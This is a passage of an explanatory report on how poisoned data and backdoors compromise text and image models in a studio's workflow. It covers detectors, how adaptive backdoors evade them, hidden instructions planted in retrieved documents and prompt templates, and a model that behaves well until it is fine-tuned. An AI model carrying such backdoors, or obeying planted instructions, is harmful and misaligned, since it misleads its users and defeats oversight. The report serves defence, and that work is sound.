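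Other evidence is less encouraging. Kumar and colleagues expect their leave-one-out signals to weaken on subjective or generative tasks, where removing a passage changes the answer even if nothing is poisoned. *MIRAGE* (2025) tests an attack that targets long answers using a single planted document. The attacker doesn't know the user's question, and uses a language model to invent questions that different kinds of people might ask. Existing defences largely failed against it.

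A studio could check the facts before the model writes any copy. The assistant would first answer short questions about the guarantee, ingredients and price, and show which documents support each answer. Once someone had checked the answers, the model would write the copy from the approved facts alone. None of these researchers tested this arrangement. It would make a false guarantee easier to notice, but it would help less against a planted document that makes a rival's paint sound more desirable without stating anything false.

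## Can poisoned training data or a tampered model be detected and repaired?

Poisoned data is easiest to remove before training, when the files can just be deleted. After training, its effects remain in the model's weights even if the files are deleted.

### Cleaning the data before training

Developers usually begin by removing duplicates. Comparing hashes finds only identical files, while comparing embeddings also finds near-copies, such as a cropped photograph. Removing duplicates catches an attacker who posts the same comment on 250 pages, and it makes a model less likely to reproduce pictures that were repeated in its training data. It misses poison that differs from item to item, such as Nightshade pictures, which start from different photographs, and the logos in the Silent Branding experiments, which appeared in otherwise unrelated scenes. To find those logos, software would have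 to compare parts of pictures instead of whole ones.

A caption check scores how well each picture matches its text and discards the worst pairs. It works against dirty-label poison, such as a picture of a cat captioned "dog". Nightshade images pass because their captions are accurate, and pictures with a hidden logo pass because captions rarely mention everything in a picture. The adaptive attack on captioners also passed because the attackers had tuned the pictures to score well.

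A developer can also run several captioners and look for pictures on which they disagree. A second captioner would expose nearly all the poison that an attacker had made for just one. The adaptive version, which Wu and colleagues optimised against eight image encoders, fooled three captioners 73%, 81% and 19% of the time. If those failures were independent, all three would be wrong together on about 11% of the poisoned pictures (0.73 × 0.81 × 0.19), and a developer who set aside every disputed picture would still miss these. The true figure is probably higher, since a picture that fools one captioner is more likely to fool another. The developer has to set the disputed pictures aside, because software that picks the best-matching caption instead lets most of the adaptive poison through.

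Outlier detection looks for examples that differ from others with the same caption. Let $h_i$ be the numbers that some model computes for the $i$-th picture of a perfume bottle, $\mu$ their average, and $v$ the direction in which the pictures vary most. One common score is

$$s_i=\big(v\cdot(h_i-\mu)\big)^2$$

If 20 of 200 bottle pictures share a perturbation, they may all lie far from the average in the same direction and get high outlier scores. This works only if the model used to measure the pictures registers the perturbation. A dog picture poisoned with Nightshade should stand out among real dog pictures in the compressed form that the attacker targeted, but it may not stand out in the features that a different model extracts. The method also assumes that poisoned pictures are in the minority. If most pictures of a rare subject are poisoned, the clean ones become the outliers. In creative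 work, the method can also flag clean pictures that are merely unusual, such as the only woodcut in an archive.

The last method starts from an odd output and works backwards. Suppose the studio's fine-tuned model has drawn an unexplained logo. For each training picture $z$ and the odd output $y$, software can calculate

$$I(z,y)=\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(y,\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights in the $t$-th saved copy of the model, $\eta_t$ is the training step size at that point, and $\nabla L$ is the direction in weight space that increases the error on a picture fastest. A large positive score means training on $z$ also made $y$ more likely. The studio can then retrain without the highest-scoring pictures and see whether the logo disappears.

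Tracing measures each picture's effect on the model, so it can find clean-label poison that looks harmless to a person. It can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered, because there is no odd output to trace, and it is less useful when thousands of examples each contribute a little. With 2,000 pictures and five saved copies of the model, the studio needs about 10,000 gradient calculations, each roughly as much work as training on one picture once. With 800 million pictures, it would need four billion calculations.

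### Watching an image model process a prompt

Someone who downloads a finished model gets the weights but rarely the training data. Most detectors for image models use the weights to observe the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. These detectors check individual prompts, so they can block a trigger when someone types it, but they can't certify that a model is free of backdoors before it is used.

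Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, use the attention maps that show which parts of a picture each word influences. In an ordinary prompt, the map for "dog" highlights the dog and the map for "beach" the sand. A trigger that forces its own picture has to suppress the other words, so all the maps come to resemble the trigger's. The simpler of two tests measures how much the maps differ:

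$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|M_i-\bar{M}\|$$

$L$ is the number of tokens, $M_i$ is the map for token $i$, and $\bar{M}$ is the average map. A prompt with $F$ below 2.5 counts as suspicious. The second test uses a classifier trained on the relationships between the maps.

The simple test caught 98% of prompts with Rickrolling triggers and 96% of prompts with triggers for VillanDiffusion, an attack that plants its backdoor in a LoRA file. But in the VillanDiffusion tests, only 66% of the prompts it flagged contained a trigger. If half the prompts in those tests were ordinary, as in the test set as a whole, it wrongly flagged about 49% of the ordinary ones. The classifier caught 95% and, on the same assumption, wrongly flagged about 23%. Either test adds less than 0.04 seconds to the 14 seconds it takes to generate a picture.

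Some backdoors don't dominate the picture. They change one object, a patch or the style, while the other words keep their normal effect. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, designed NaviT2I for these cases. It masks each meaningful word in turn and measures how far the model's internal activations move. In simplified form, if $c$ is the prompt and $c_k$ the prompt without word $k$, the score is

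$$\delta_k=\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{N_\ell}\,\|A_\ell(c)-A_\ell(c_k)\|_1$$

where $A_\ell$ are the $N_\ell$ activations in layer $\ell$. A word whose score is far above the others' is probably a trigger. The software needs only the first generation step. When the researchers switched between a triggered and an ordinary prompt partway through a picture, the early prompt decided whether the backdoor worked, even if the later one controlled more of the steps. The check takes 7% to 14% of the normal generation time.

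*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on five known attacks, using 1,000 triggered and 1,000 ordinary prompts for each. The paper's own method, NDDL, learns from clean prompts how a picture normally changes at each step of generation, and flags prompts whose pictures develop differently. UFID, the only method here that doesn't need the model's weights, slightly varies the prompt and checks whether the pictures stay unusually similar. The last two columns of the table come from Chen and colleagues, who designed their cat-and-butterfly backdoor to evade detectors of this kind.

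| Detector | Accuracy on five known attacks | Triggered prompts flagged, evasive attack | Prompts flagged on a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 53–72% | 20% | 19% |
| T2IShield, simple test | 73–86% (version not stated) | 26% | 11% |
| T2IShield, classifier | – | 2% | 5% |
| NaviT2I | 80–96% | 12% | 10% |
| NDDL | 97–99% | – | – |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy in the first column. Zhai and colleagues report that NaviT2I withstands the adaptive attacks they tested, but against the later attack, it flagged triggered prompts hardly more often than it flagged prompts on a clean model. NDDL has the best results so far, though the five attacks were older methods not designed to evade it. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, NDDL's accuracy fell to 91%, NaviT2I's to 84% and UFID's to 42%.

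The two papers also report different detection rates for the same attacks. Li and colleagues give NaviT2I an accuracy of 94.8% on the EvilEdit attack, which means it caught at least 89.6% of the triggered prompts. Chen and colleagues found that it caught 22%. For T2IShield on the BadT2I attack, the rate is at least 69.6% in Li's paper and at most 13.6% in Chen's. Different triggers and thresholds could explain the gaps, but a studio can't assume it would get any of these rates.

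False alarms matter more in daily use than in these balanced tests. If a studio entered 200 prompts a day into a clean model, the T2IShield classifier would give about 11 false warnings a day and UFID about 37.

A platform would prefer to examine a downloaded plugin file before anyone uses it. Chen and colleagues, who built the poisoned style plugins, report that even an advanced detector performed poorly at this and wrongly flagged nearly half of the clean plugins. Li and colleagues' detectors were highly accurate on a backdoor in a LoRA file, but they had the easier task of examining prompts that already contained the trigger.

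### Scanning a language model for a trigger

Microsoft researchers have tried to clear or condemn a language model without knowing its trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poison. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Poisoned models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, trigger included.
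2. It collects the strings that recur across these outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the effect. A trigger tends to draw little attention from the rest of the prompt, makes the output more predictable and replaces the normal answer.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on further questions. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

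Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made the model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 21%. The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to fragments of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore fragments, but they didn't test this.

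Later work shows that the scanner can miss poisoning that doesn't depend on a trigger phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested it on 18 models that researchers had poisoned to give biased answers in particular tasks, without any trigger. The scanner flagged none of them because it was searching for a trigger, although fragments of the biased content appeared in the text it extracted from all 18. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) makes the same point about trigger searches in general. This is a serious gap for the studio, because a copywriting model that always favours one paint maker needs no trigger.

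Two other models in the *Localize-and-Detect* tests did have triggers, which worked every time but never appeared in the leaked text. Their makers had trained them to predict only the answers, and this training did little to teach them to reproduce the prompts. Models are often fine-tuned this way, and an attacker could choose the method to keep triggers from leaking.

A model is less likely to leak a trigger based on meaning than one that is a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the defender already knows what the backdoor does and only has to find the situation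 that activates it. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed on more realistic ones.

*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights, reports that a simple lookup of individual tokens recovered triggers that a more elaborate search for prompts had missed. Some of the poisoned models also had unusual scores on truthfulness tests, which could give a buyer a reason to inspect them more closely.

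### What repair achieves

The most obvious repair is to train the model further on clean data, but the results are mixed. Clean training slowly weakened the backdoor that switched a model to German, and it removed most planted brand preferences. However, the cat-and-butterfly backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on clean data, whether they retrained the whole model or only a LoRA. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier experiments on language models in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training on hostile prompts made the backdoors harder to detect.

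Lin (2026) reports better results with Locphylax, a method in which the defender adds new backdoors with triggers they choose. This draws the model's internal representations of the hidden and new backdoors together, and the defender then trains the model to respond normally. The method kept accuracy within 0.5% of the original and cut the average attack success rate to 4.4%, so if a copywriter typed the trigger in 100 briefs, four or five would still go wrong.

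Pruning removes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Chen and colleagues tried it on their backdoored Stable Diffusion 1.5. A lower FID is better, and a higher match score means the pictures follow the prompt better.

| Share pruned | Attack success | FID | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23.8 | 25.3 |
| 30% | 97% | 27.3 | 23.2 |
| 40% | 63% | 29.5 | 21.9 |
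| 50% | 0% | 47.5 | 17.4 |

By the time the backdoor stopped working, the model had lost almost a third of its prompt-match score.

Merging a poisoned plugin with a clean one weakens the hidden behaviour but doesn't remove it. In one of the plugin tests, merging also made the behaviour less well hidden, as sexual images meant for holders of a secret key turned up in 4% to 10% of pictures made with only the two plugins' style words.

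A defender who knows the trigger can try to erase it. T2IShield finds the trigger by splitting a suspicious prompt in half, generating a picture from each half, keeping the half that reproduces the original picture, and repeating until one token is left. The search takes about 40 seconds per prompt. Software then edits the model to treat the trigger like an empty prompt. An editing method called ReFACT took about a minute and cut attack success from 97% to 1%. It also raised the pictures' similarity to those from prompts without the trigger from 0.52 to 0.85. A second method, UCE, cut average attack success to 20% but left similarity at 0.53, so many pictures were neither the attacker's nor what the user had asked for.

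Users can also change their prompts instead of repairing the model. *PEPPER* (2025) rewrites each prompt as a longer one that uses quite different words but should produce a similar picture. Swapping in synonyms isn't enough, because backdoors also respond to words similar to the trigger. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) notes that an earlier defence, which altered characters and words in the prompt, stopped triggers well but greatly reduced the quality of normal pictures.

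Starting again from a clean copy is the most reliable repair, provided that the copy and the new training data are both clean. If the poison is still in the archive, retraining puts it back. The studio can afford to start again because it can download the original base model and retrain a style plugin in minutes. The base model's developer may have to repeat all of pretraining, which costs far more.

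### When the trigger stops working

If a repaired model responds normally to the trigger, that shows only that this trigger no longer works in the prompts tested. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers in backdoored language models. An attacker may also have planted more than one backdoor, as in the experiment that put 500 in a single image model.

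Editing the part of the model that reacts to a trigger may not remove the behaviour either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switched from English to French or German when triggered. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Other features controlled it, and some of these could cause it without any trigger.

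The attack can also cause damage unrelated to the trigger. Chen and Zhu found that a backdoored text encoder spoiled ordinary requests for black-and-white pictures. They argue that erasing the trigger changes how the encoder handles one word but leaves the distortion around that word in place. They infer this from what the edit changes and don't test it on a repaired model. They suggest realigning the encoder with a clean one across many kinds of prompt, which is possible only if a clean encoder is available.

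Further training can itself trigger an attack. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which a model behaved well until its new owner fine-tuned it. A studio should therefore test a model again after repairing it, using ordinary briefs as well as the known trigger.

### Testing a hosted model from outside

A studio that rents its text model can use almost none of these methods because it can't see the training data or the weights. Microsoft says its scanner doesn't work on models that customers can reach only through an online interface, and it hasn't tried the scanner on models that handle images as well as text. UFID needs only generated pictures, but it was the least accurate detector in Li and colleagues' comparison.

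A studio can screen its own prompts for strange text, though this catches only crude triggers. In tests reported in *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a gibberish detector flagged 70% of prompts in which the attacker had replaced letters with look-alike characters, but only 4% to 6% of prompts with an inserted word.

What remains is to send prompts and examine the answers. If a fault appears in a share $p$ of outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the studio needs

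$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A studio needs 2,995 prompts, or about 3,000, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 1,000 outputs, and 299 for a fault that appears once in 100. If it examines 3,000 outputs and finds no fault, it can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about one in 1,000.

At the 14 seconds per picture that Wang and colleagues measured, 3,000 pictures would take one graphics card about 12 hours. Reviewers then have to recognise the fault, and if they miss it 30% of the time, the studio needs about 4,300 pictures.

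The calculation holds only for prompts like the ones in the test. Suppose the trigger is "summer sale", which appears in one of every 50 of the studio's briefs and works half the time. The fault then affects one output in 100, so testing the model on 300 past briefs would probably reveal it. Three thousand general-knowledge questions might never contain the phrase. If the trigger is a secret key of eight random lowercase letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and no realistic number of prompts would find it.

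A single fault does not prove tampering, since even clean plugins sometimes put a Nike logo on sportswear. The studio can send the same prompts to an unrelated model and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Such a difference could justify changing supplier, but the studio would still need the supplier's records to learn whether anyone had planted the fault. The host may also replace the model without changing its name, in which case the studio could learn little about the new version from the old one's 3,000 answers.

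## How can a studio secure its whole AI workflow?

A studio can limit who changes its files, check the files for changes, and restore earlier copies, even though it can't reliably tell a poisoned file from a good one. The table follows the advertising studio's pipeline from its archive to its finished work.

| Step | Control | Threat it stops | Threat it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture archive | Fixed versions, with a hash for every file | Someone swapping or altering a picture unnoticed | Pictures that were already bad when the studio hashed them |
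| New pictures | A record of source and licence | Files that nobody can account for | A supplier who lies or unknowingly passes on poison |
| Brand-document store | Few people with write access, and quarantine for new files | Outsiders planting a document | Misuse of a trusted account |
| Models and plugins | Signature or hash check, safetensors files only | Tampered copies and code hidden in pickle files | A dishonest maker |
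| Add-ons | A separate machine without open internet access | Theft of passwords and client files | Changes to pictures and plugins on that machine |
| AI assistant | Least privilege, meaning only the access its job requires | Hidden instructions that make it send or delete things | False claims in the copy it writes |
| Model updates | The same test briefs before and after | Faults that ordinary briefs reveal | Rare or secret triggers |
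| Finished work | Human review | Visible logos and false claims | Whatever the reviewer misses |
| All steps | Logs and clean copies | Permanent damage to the studio's files | Damage older than the oldest copy, and work already published |

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same number, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

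The studio can fix a version of its 2,000-picture archive in four steps:

1. Software computes the hash $h_i=H(f_i)$ of every picture and every caption file. It includes the captions because an attacker can create a dirty-label poison by changing the caption alone.
2. It joins the hashes end to end and hashes the result, which gives one number for the whole archive: $R=H(h_1\,\|\,h_2\,\|\dots\|\,h_n)$.
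3. Someone saves $R$ and the list of hashes where the people who edit the archive can't change them.
4. Before each fine-tuning, the software computes $R$ again. If it differs, comparing the old and new lists shows which files changed.

*AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners, advises organisations to abort a training run if the database fails its check, and then to audit the whole database. It also recommends saving each cropped or resized picture as a new entry, with a note of what changed. A studio can do this because it controls its own archive. On the open web, site owners resize pictures without telling anyone, so a hash check also rejects many harmless pictures.

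A hash doesn't show who made a file. If a hacker replaces a model on a download page, they can also replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature prevents this by using a pair of keys. The maker keeps the private key secret and publishes the other one. To sign a file $f$, the maker's software combines its hash with the private key, and the studio's software checks the file it received, $f'$, with the public key:

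$$s=\mathrm{Sign}\big(k_{\text{private}},H(f)\big),\qquad \mathrm{Verify}\big(k_{\text{public}},H(f'),s\big)$$

The check succeeds only if the two files are identical and the signature came from the matching private key. The studio also needs to know that the public key belongs to the maker. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, can vouch for this by signing the key.

Suppose a freelancer delivers 20 pictures with a hidden logo on Monday, and the studio hashes and signs them on Tuesday. Every later check will pass because the pictures haven't changed since Tuesday, but the checks can't show whether they were clean before then. The hashes can still help the studio trace where the logo came from. If the studio knows that the March version of its dataset was clean and the hashes of those files still match, the logo must have come in with files added later.

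Checking the whole file also protects parts of a model that comparing weights would miss. In July 2026, MITRE ATLAS (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, added a technique in which the attacker changes the template that some model files include for assembling prompts. The altered template can insert hidden instructions into every request while the weights stay the same. A hash of the whole file would reveal the change if the studio has the original maker's hash for comparison. If a plugin's maker has published neither a hash nor a signature, the studio can record the hash of the copy it tested and use it to detect a different file later substituted under the same name.

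### Content credentials and what happens when they disappear

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for content credentials, which are signed records of a picture's history. A camera or editing program that supports the standard attaches a manifest to the file. The manifest can record which program made the picture, whether it used generative AI and what edits followed. It also contains a hash of the picture, and the program signs the whole record. When someone edits the picture in another supporting program, that program adds a new signed manifest that refers to the old one. If someone changes the pixels without updating the manifest, the hash no longer matches.

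Credentials help a studio most at intake, where they could show that a stock picture came from an AI generator. Adobe's customers could not tell this from the word "licensed". But the signature covers the manifest's statements, which can be incomplete or false. The NSA guidance quotes a warning that this metadata doesn't let anyone determine whether content is "true". For example, a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a doctored print. If an illustrator adds a poisoning perturbation in a program that supports credentials, the history may list an edit without revealing its purpose.

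Credentials are also easy to lose. Many websites and messaging apps discard metadata when they resize or compress a picture, a screenshot doesn't contain the original's manifest, and anyone can delete the manifest on purpose. The viewer then sees a picture without credentials rather than a failed check. Most pictures on the web have no credentials either, so a missing manifest is weak evidence of tampering.

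The C2PA standard also allows a program to recover a picture's manifest after someone has stripped the metadata. The program looks up the manifest in an online database, using either an invisible watermark already in the picture or a fingerprint computed from its general appearance. However, watermarks and fingerprints have to tolerate small changes such as compression, so a copy with a faint added perturbation may lead to the original's manifest, which describes the clean picture. The exact hash in the manifest would not match the altered copy, but it would not match a harmlessly compressed copy either, so the studio could not tell from the mismatch alone which one it had.

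The studio should ask suppliers for original files, check any credentials before resizing the files, and save the result of the check with each file's hash, source and licence. It should record a picture without credentials as "origin not verified" and ask the supplier about it if the picture matters.

### Documents that wait and assistants that can't act alone

Suppose five staff, three clients and twelve suppliers can all write to the brand-document store, and each account has a 1% chance per year of misuse or theft. The chance of at least one incident in a year is $1-0.99^{20}$, or 18%. If only the staff can write there, it falls to 5%. The 1% is made up, but the risk grows with the number of accounts even if the studio trusts everyone who has one.

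Clients and suppliers can send their documents to a quarantine folder that the retriever can't search. Someone other than the sender then checks the important facts against the client's current product sheet, gives the document an owner and an expiry date, and moves it to the searchable store. The delay helps only if someone reads the files before moving them. Similarly, holding back Wikipedia's snapshots would help only because volunteers correct articles in the meantime.

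The assistant's saved notes need similar treatment, since a false claim can remain in them after the page it came from is gone. MITRE ATLAS recommends recording the source of every memory update and keeping known good versions, so that the owner can isolate a suspicious note or restore a version saved before it appeared.

Least privilege limits the damage from a hidden instruction that gets past these checks. The copywriters' assistant needs to read brand documents, but it doesn't need to change them, send email or publish advertisements. Read-only access to the documents also stops the assistant from saving its own mistakes as source material. MITRE ATLAS also suggests that once untrusted material enters the assistant's prompt, the software should block its tools or ask a person to confirm each use. An assistant that had opened a supplier's PDF could keep drafting copy, but it could not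 forward a client's files to an address in the PDF.

Approvals take time, and people who have to approve 200 requests a day will probably stop reading them. MITRE ATLAS therefore matches oversight to the consequences of each action. The studio might let the assistant rename drafts freely, require one approval before it sends a file to a client, and never let it delete originals. These limits don't prevent the assistant from repeating a false fifteen-year guarantee, because it can do that without tools.

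### A separate machine for add-ons

The studio should run ComfyUI and its add-ons on a machine that has no saved passwords and holds only the pictures for the current job, so that there is little to steal. A firewall should block incoming connections from the internet and any outgoing ones the studio has not approved. Such a firewall would have stopped the password-stealing node from sending anything out and the mining software that Censys found from downloading itself again.

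Installation is hard to secure because new nodes often download other software and some run code as soon as they install. The studio can download the packages on a different machine without running them, record their hashes, and copy them to the isolated machine. It should also keep a clean copy of the whole installation and restore it after trying an unfamiliar add-on. A malicious node could still alter pictures or replace a style plugin on the isolated machine, so the studio should take only finished images from it and never copy its plugins into the main archive.

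### Testing updates, reviewing work and going back

Before it changes a model, the studio can run the same 300 past briefs through the old and new versions. That is enough to reveal most faults that affect at least one output in 100. The set should include recurring phrases such as "summer sale", requests for black-and-white pictures, and product comparisons with the brand names swapped. Small differences will appear by chance. For example, if the old version favoured one paint maker in 12 of 300 answers and the new one in 24, the increase is only just larger than chance would usually produce, so the studio should run more briefs before it blames anyone. If the studio rents the model, it should ask the host for a version that won't change, or repeat the test regularly if the host doesn't offer one.

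For some attacks, human review works better on finished work than on incoming pictures. The faint logos that Sun, Rajan and colleagues hid in reference pictures, for example, often became noticeable only after an image editor turned them into a visible design. A reviewer should view all of a campaign's pictures side by side to notice a repeated emblem, and check each factual claim against the client's product sheet. Asking the assistant to confirm a claim is unreliable because it may retrieve the same false document again.

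For each published piece, a log should record the model version, plugins, prompt, retrieved documents and reviewer. If the studio later discovers a false product sheet, it can search the log for every advertisement that used it. The NSA recommends a signed record to which people can add entries but not change old ones. One way to build this is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

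$$e_i=H(e_{i-1}\,\|\,r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the new record. Changing an old record changes every hash after it. Someone who controls the entire log could recompute all of those hashes, so the studio should regularly save the latest hash somewhere else.

A studio needs clean backups that go back further than the time it takes to notice a fault. If it keeps four weekly backups and discovers a poisoned picture after six weeks, all four contain the picture. Keeping one copy per quarter as well would solve this at little cost. Restoring the archive repairs only part of the damage. A model that the studio fine-tuned in those six weeks has learned from the picture, and the assistant may have saved notes based on documents from the same supplier.

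### What the official guidance offers

Four widely used voluntary guides cover parts of this plan. NIST maintains the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The guide from the NSA and its partners focuses on data. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) ranks the risks of applications built on language models, and MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' techniques and matching defences.

| Guide | Version | Most useful for | Main limit for a studio |
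|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | March 2025 | Naming attacks and defences consistently | Doesn't set out a plan for a particular business |
| NSA and partners | May 2025 | Hashes, signatures and records of data | Assumes staff and systems that a small studio lacks |
| OWASP GenAI Security Project, Top 10 | August 2026 | Deciding which risks of a text assistant to tackle first | Covers language models, not image models or style plugins |
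| MITRE ATLAS | Monthly updates (July 2026 release) | Checking which attacks have happened outside laboratories | Lists defences without ranking them |

The two most recent guides put more weight on what an AI system can do than on whether someone can fool it. In OWASP's 2026 ranking, excessive agency (giving an AI system more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs) rose from sixth place to third, while data and model poisoning fell from fourth to fifth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and incident records for one-quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. The gap between the votes and the incident records was widest for misinformation, which practitioners placed near the bottom but which was near the top in the incident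 records. Its high place in those records supports checking facts in finished copy, even if the studio has never seen an attack.

MITRE grades each attack technique by the evidence for it. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as having worked in research, "demonstrated" as having worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" as having been used by an attacker in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter for sorting techniques by grade. In the July 2026 release, training-data poisoning and malware in model files are both "realized", while publishing a poisoned dataset is only "demonstrated". The grade for training-data poisoning doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a commercial image generator, because a single incident is enough for "realized" and the entry also covers older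 systems that classify or predict.

Some of the NSA guidance needs updating. It recommends adding clean training data to outnumber a small amount of poison. This should help against Nightshade, which needs more poisoned images when there are more clean pictures of the same subject. But Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean text doesn't dilute a text backdoor. The guidance also treats a slow decline in performance as probable data drift, a natural change in the data a system receives, and an abrupt change as a probable attack. A good backdoor causes neither kind of change on ordinary requests, and a sudden change in a rented model may mean that the host has updated it.

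The NSA also advises customers to seek formal certification that a model's training data contained no known compromised material. A large publisher might get that in a contract, but a five-person studio probably can't. The developers of some popular image models have published nothing about their training data. Even a truthful certificate would cover only poisoned data that somebody had already found.

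### Does the EU's AI Act require any of this?

Article 15 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) explicitly mentions poisoning and calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pre-trained components. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs become new inputs. But the article applies only to high-risk AI systems, and the duty to comply falls mainly on the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name.

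These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists employment, education, law enforcement and essential services among the Annex III areas. Annex III does not list ordinary tools for writing copy, drawing pictures or composing music.

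A creative company could still come under Article 15 through what it builds. Annex III includes systems for targeting job advertisements and, with some exceptions, systems intended to influence how people vote. A studio that sold a tool for writing and targeting job advertisements could therefore have to meet the poisoning requirement. Using a general image generator to illustrate the advertisements would not normally make that generator high-risk. Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on high-risk classification, which may settle some borderline cases.

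Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate cybersecurity duty under Article 55, which may give a studio's rented text model some legal protection. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in both articles. The words "where appropriate" also leave open how much protection against poisoning is enough.

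The Act's marking rules affect creative tools more directly. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as AI-made in a form that software can read. According to White & Case, this requirement applied from 2 August 2026 to new systems and from 2 December 2026 to those already on the market. Cobalt says a voluntary code of practice on marking is available. The marks could help the studio keep AI pictures out of its store of original photographs, but they don't show whether someone has poisoned the generator.

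### Where to start

For a five-person studio, the best order depends on likely damage and on how much work each control takes.

1. Keep offline copies of original photographs, brand documents and working models. They allow recovery from attacks, accidents and broken disks alike.
2. Put add-ons on a separate machine and refuse pickle files. Criminals have already attacked ComfyUI users, and one stolen password can expose every client.
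3. Let one person approve brand documents and set their expiry dates. A single false sheet can determine what an advertisement claims.
4. Review every factual claim and look at each campaign's pictures together. The studio publishes little enough to check all of it.
5. Remove the assistant's power to send, publish or delete. If it already has these powers, this should move up to second place, because changing the settings takes only minutes.
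6. Hash the archive and save a set of test briefs. These mostly reveal that something has changed, which helps more once the studio has a clean copy to go back to.

The studio can put off signing its own files, since five people can usually find out who changed a picture by asking.

A large publisher should begin with individual accounts, narrow write permissions and quarantine, because hundreds of people may supply its documents and one false entry in a shared store can reach many publications. It should then add signed records and automatic hash checks, since nobody will remember where each file came from. After that, it should restrict its AI agents, test model updates on a small group of users before everyone gets them, and write requirements about sources and training data into its contracts. The publisher needs clean copies as much as the studio does. It probably has a backup system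 already, but should check that the system covers models, document indexes and assistants' memories.

Complete human review is harder at that scale. Suppose the publisher produces 10,000 pieces a month, and 20 of them repeat a false claim. Reviewing a random 500 gives about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20, but finds only one on average. If reviewers find one, a log of the documents retrieved for each piece could lead them to the others. The publisher should review everything about health, safety, prices or guarantees, and sample the rest.

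Experiments support some parts of these plans. Shumailov and colleagues' results support keeping the original data, and Ahmed and colleagues' results support stating when a document expires. Hash checks reliably detect changed files but also reject harmless changes. The evidence on human review is mixed, because people often miss faint marks and well-hidden logos in single pictures.

Write limits, quarantine, isolation, least privilege and logging come from general security practice. No one seems to have published a measurement of how many poisoning incidents they prevent in creative work. Some of them prevent certain harms by design. For example, an assistant without an email tool can't send email, whatever it reads. Quarantine offers no such guarantee, because it depends on how well a person checks the documents.
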